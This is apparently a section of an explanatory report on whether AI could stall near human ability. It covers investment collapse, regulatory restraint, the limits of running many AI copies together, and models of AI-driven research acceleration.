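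Anthropic's results suggest that customers will pay billions for AI that is still worse than professionals at much of their work. We can't tell from these results how much more the same customers would pay for AI that is better than any professional.

### If investment collapses first

Investors could run out of patience before anyone builds superhuman AI. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft put $497 billion into buildings and equipment, almost exactly the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). They can't increase spending much faster than their income without borrowing, cutting other costs or using savings. *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Finance.ua's summary of *Financial Times* reporting, adds that the largest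 technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results.

OpenAI is a particular risk because so many other companies depend on it. Hindustan Times reports that it has agreed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or 15 times its annualised revenue. If it can't pay, suppliers such as Oracle and Nvidia lose a major customer. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* describes how slow sales at OpenAI could make investors question chip spending across the industry, though it cautions that weak sales at one company don't mean demand for chips is collapsing.

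A collapse isn't inevitable. Anthropic raised at least $81 billion when it sold shares to the public, and by early December its shares traded about 45% above their initial price. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to last about three years at its reported rate of cash burn. But both companies would need much more money to keep increasing their training budgets at the recent pace.

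If investment did collapse, much of what it had paid for would remain. New owners could copy and run the trained models. Data centres and their power connections would go to creditors or buyers, probably for a fraction of their cost, as happened to many fibre-optic networks after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s. Chips would become outdated within several years, and some unpublished methods might be lost as research teams broke up. But published research would still be available, and many researchers would find other employers.

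Suppose training budgets fell by 90% and then stayed flat. If hardware and algorithms kept improving as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each year a dollar would buy 4.5 times as much effective compute as the year before, and developers would regain their old level of effective compute in about 18 months. If algorithms stopped improving, the recovery would take nearly six years, or longer if chipmakers also cut their research. A crash could therefore delay superhuman AI by years, but it would prevent it permanently only if investors kept refusing to pay for it as its price fell.

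### Holding AI back by choice

People could also keep AI below superhuman ability on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI developers to release new capabilities more slowly because of the risks. The Straits Times notes, however, that Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI. A company that holds back alone risks losing customers to its rivals, so lasting restraint would probably require rules that bind all the leading developers in several countries. Such rules could keep AI near human level for a long time, but governments could lift them at any time, unlike a limit set by nature or cost.

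## Whether many human-level systems together exceed human ability

A limit on each AI system's ability, whether natural or set by law, would not limit how many systems a company could run. People in groups already achieve things that none of them could alone, such as designing an airliner. A large enough group of AI systems might likewise exceed human ability, even if each system only matched a skilled professional in every field.

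Human teams already outdo the best individual at many tasks, so a group of AI systems would have to outperform large, well-organised groups of human experts to count as a superintelligence. To do that, it would need more members, faster members or better organisation than those groups have.

### The case for the group

Genewein and colleagues imagine that individual systems level off near human ability while effective compute keeps growing. They cite a rough estimate that the AI workforce could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company able to run 1,000 copies of a system today could run more than 15 million in three years. Each copy might also think much faster than a person and pass on what it learned. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that billions of fast copies would fall short of superintelligence, even if none of them was a genius.

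An AI organisation might also be easier to manage. A human manager can follow only a few conversations at once, so large companies need layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. The company could add workers within hours and pause them when the work ran out.

The argument that many human-level systems together exceed human ability is weaker if each system only matches the median person, which is the standard Genewein and colleagues use for AGI. A million people who don't know calculus can't prove a theorem about fluid flow by dividing up the work, though some of them could learn.

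Speed helps a capable worker more than an incapable one. The AI researcher Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. But a system that already reasoned like a good scientist could use the extra thinking time to solve harder problems.

Size alone doesn't reliably let a group exceed individual human ability. In 1999, Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. A group that votes won't choose a move that nearly every member misses.

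### Duplicated work and fixed delays

Suppose output grows with the square root of the number of copies, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Then 1,000 copies do about 32 times the work of one, and doubling the output takes four times as many copies. Each unit of work costs about 32 times as much as it would from a single copy.

Some steps take the same time however many workers there are. If a tenth of a job can't be sped up, and N copies divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

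1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/N).

No number of copies can make it more than ten times faster. The table compares the two rules.

| Copies | Work done under the square-root rule | Speed-up if a tenth of the job is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 9.9 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 10.0 times |

If a drug takes ten years to develop, and one of those years is spent waiting to see how patients respond, even a million copies of a human-level AI would need at least a year. A single copy running a thousand times faster would avoid duplicated work but would also have to wait for the patients. A group can sometimes save time by running a thousand experiments at once, but it then needs a thousand sets of equipment.

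### Copies that make the same mistakes

A thousand human experts can often correct each other because they have studied in different places and made different errors, but a thousand copies of one model have the same training and may all miss the same thing.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters when a group averages its estimates. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, then N members are worth

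N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 9.9 independent experts, and a million are worth 10. (These are the same numbers as in the last column of the table, because the two formulas are equivalent.)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many agents in a real group of language models contribute independent evidence, by fitting a two-parameter law to a small trial. Larger groups still help if one of the parameters, β, is above zero, but if it is close to zero, the group has a hard ceiling and further agents add almost nothing.

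Developers can make a group more varied by giving its members different instructions or by mixing models. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents running one company's model checked work done with another company's model. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain from working together. They think today's groups benefit mostly from working in parallel, because the members' specialisation is often superficial.

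### How groups of agents perform

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using up to 100 agents on 12 tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up code for AI chips and writing formal proofs. Each agent ran the same fairly small model for 12 hours. When the agents worked separately and the program kept the best result, 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 did. The best of ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12.

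Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. On each task, scores fell when the single team grew from 64 agents to 100. Members tended to copy whichever solution was ahead. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team but can make a large one stop exploring. These results for large teams are tentative because Wang and colleagues ran each size only one to five times, and the forum's index showed only new or unread posts to the biggest teams.

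A group of weaker systems can beat stronger ones. Teams of agents running a smaller model scored higher on four of eight tasks than five GPT-5.6 Sol agents that cost the same.

Teams may do better if developers train them to work together. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to run as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. Training rewarded all of them for the group's result. The full organisation scored 39.0% on a test of olympiad-level proofs, compared with 23.8% for one agent. Across 12 benchmarks, most of the improvement came from using more computing, since a single agent that wrote as much text as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the gain. However, the single agent took about three times as long.

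Zarov and colleagues also measured how output grew with the number of specialists, N. On long tasks, the amount of code grew as N^0.41, slightly slower than the square root, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.31 on tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification, and 0.66 on open-ended tasks, where eight specialists wrote 3.9 times as much. Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work. N also excludes the chief executive, which lowers the exponent. Even if output were exactly proportional to the total number of agents, the measured exponent would be about 0.73, so on open-ended tasks output per agent may have fallen only slightly as specialists were added.

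Coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If each agent had kept in touch with every other, it would have taken up 96% with eight. The agents avoided this by communicating mostly through a few central members. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% during training. So AI organisations may need hierarchies too, at least while their members communicate by writing messages that others have to read.

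A manager can also slow a team down. Wang and colleagues tested teams in which one agent assigned all the work and the others could not talk to each other. On three tasks, these teams did worse than agents working separately, because workers had to wait for the manager. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that a well-chosen structure can limit coordination overhead as groups grow.

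Other studies also find diminishing returns. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that adding copies of one model didn't steadily improve performance, and attributed this to coordination overhead. *AIRA_2* (2026) models the scores of AI research agents as a function of the logarithm of their number multiplied by the logarithm of their working time. Under that formula, going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds about as much to the product as going from 10 to 100. But the formula assumes a maximum score of 100, so we can't use it to determine whether a group could exceed what the test measures.

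*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that coordination helps less once a single agent does well. But when Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model, teams still helped clearly on the tasks that the model found hard. A group of human-level systems would add little on ordinary work and more on problems that defeat individual experts.

The largest groups have been much bigger than those in these studies. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final Navier–Stokes proof. If all of them worked for the full 88 hours that the solution reportedly took, their combined hours equal about 440 years of full-time work by one person. If the proof holds, this is the best example so far of a very large group solving a problem that had defeated human specialists. But each agent may also have been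 exceptionally good at mathematics, so we can't tell how much their number mattered.

Human checking could become another fixed delay. In one run described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the agents wrote more notes on the first day than the researchers could read in a week.

### Could the group raise its own ceiling?

Human-level systems could also do AI research and try to build something better than themselves. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord examines how such a process might unfold. He starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

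rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

- A is the level of technology. In recent models of AI research, it is how efficiently AI uses computing.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The square-root rule corresponds to a λ of 0.5.
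- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it were 0, a fixed number of researchers would improve A by the same percentage every year. The higher it is, the faster that percentage falls as A rises.

If AI does the research, better technology also supplies more researchers. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so L equals the available compute, C, multiplied by A. With compute fixed, the rate of improvement is then proportional to

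A^(1 + λ − β).

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, because the extra copies more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The next table shows how long each doubling of A would take if the first took 12 months.

| λ | β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 41.8 months |
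| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months |

In the last row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite, and takes such results as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before then.

The equation describes growth in efficiency, so it predicts more human-level researchers but not smarter ones. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making systems more intelligent. A million such researchers might well overcome a limit set by the training method, though not one set by the task itself.

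### The time each round takes

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Researchers must design a better system and developers must build it before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It can be decades for new chip-making machinery, months for a better training process, or seconds for a change to the software around a model. The fastest kinds of improvement probably run out soon if nothing else changes.

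Ord cites a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. In his example, the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The doublings take four years in total, after which the speed is infinite.

Suppose every round takes at least three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, so after four years computers are 32 times faster. After that, their speed doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. This growth is extremely fast, but the speed never becomes infinite. Ord proves that larger gains per round can't change this. The speed can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit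 before it.

Ord thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. At first, human researchers set the pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a high but steady percentage. Finally it levels off as A nears one of the ceilings described earlier. A simple equation for the last two phases is

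rate of improvement in A = kA × (1 − A/K),

where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. Growth falls to half its initial percentage when A is half of K, and to a tenth when A is 90% of K. Nothing in the equation puts K near the human level.

Progress could be dramatic even without this acceleration. If AI simply made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Ord also warns that we can't tell from the returns over a limited period whether growth will keep accelerating, because the returns may change later.

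### If each gain is smaller than the last

Walsh argues that a system could improve itself forever without improving very much. If each gain is half the last, he says, ability never more than doubles. For example, a system that starts at 100 points and first gains 50 would then gain 25, 12.5 and so on, approaching 200 without passing it.

The limit depends on the size of the first gain, since all the gains add up to twice that amount. A system that starts at 100 never passes 120 if the first gain is 10 points, but approaches 300 if the first gain is 100. Walsh's claim is therefore true only if the first gain is no more than half the starting level.

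In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If the second gain is half the first, the third is a third of the first, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total eventually passes any level, but it rises very slowly. The total takes 12,367 rounds to reach ten times the first gain, or about 3,000 years at three months a round. Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but gains like these would matter in practice only if the rounds became very short.

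Neither series gives a reason for AI to stop at human level. A system that matched the best scientists and then doubled its ability would clearly be superhuman, though doubling is hard to define without an agreed scale. Walsh predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, and argued only that it would not improve explosively after that.

Another objection, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at learning. Programs that recognised speech very well did not improve the algorithms that had trained them. This objection was fair for the narrow programs of 2016, but a system that matched human professionals at everything would also match them at designing learning algorithms.

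### AI in AI research so far

AI has already improved some of the tools used to build it. Ord mentions a faster method for multiplying matrices that AI found in 2022, and Genewein and colleagues mention improvements to the circuits of chips already in production. A program can score both kinds of work.

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by its model Claude, under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. These estimates may be biased because Anthropic used its own models to make them. Despite the rise, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

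The two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the time research takes. In the report described earlier, METR found that progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025 and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. AI may therefore be speeding up research by less than a factor of two.

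Running more copies might not remove the remaining obstacles. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents running two different companies' models made most of the same mistakes in open-ended research. A thousand such agents might write a thousand papers with similar errors unless something led them to make different choices. Running the copies would also take up chips that their experiments need.

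### What AI researchers expected

In the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, respondents had to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and within thirty years.

| Survey | Within two years (median answer) | Within thirty years (median answer) |
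|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 10% | 60% |

Most respondents therefore thought a rapid jump unlikely, but in 2022 the typical respondent thought vastly better machines would probably follow within a generation. However, the question counted machines as vastly better if they were vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so someone who expected AI to stop at human ability and then become very cheap could have answered 100%. The answers also predate today's systems, since even the later survey was done before ChatGPT's release.
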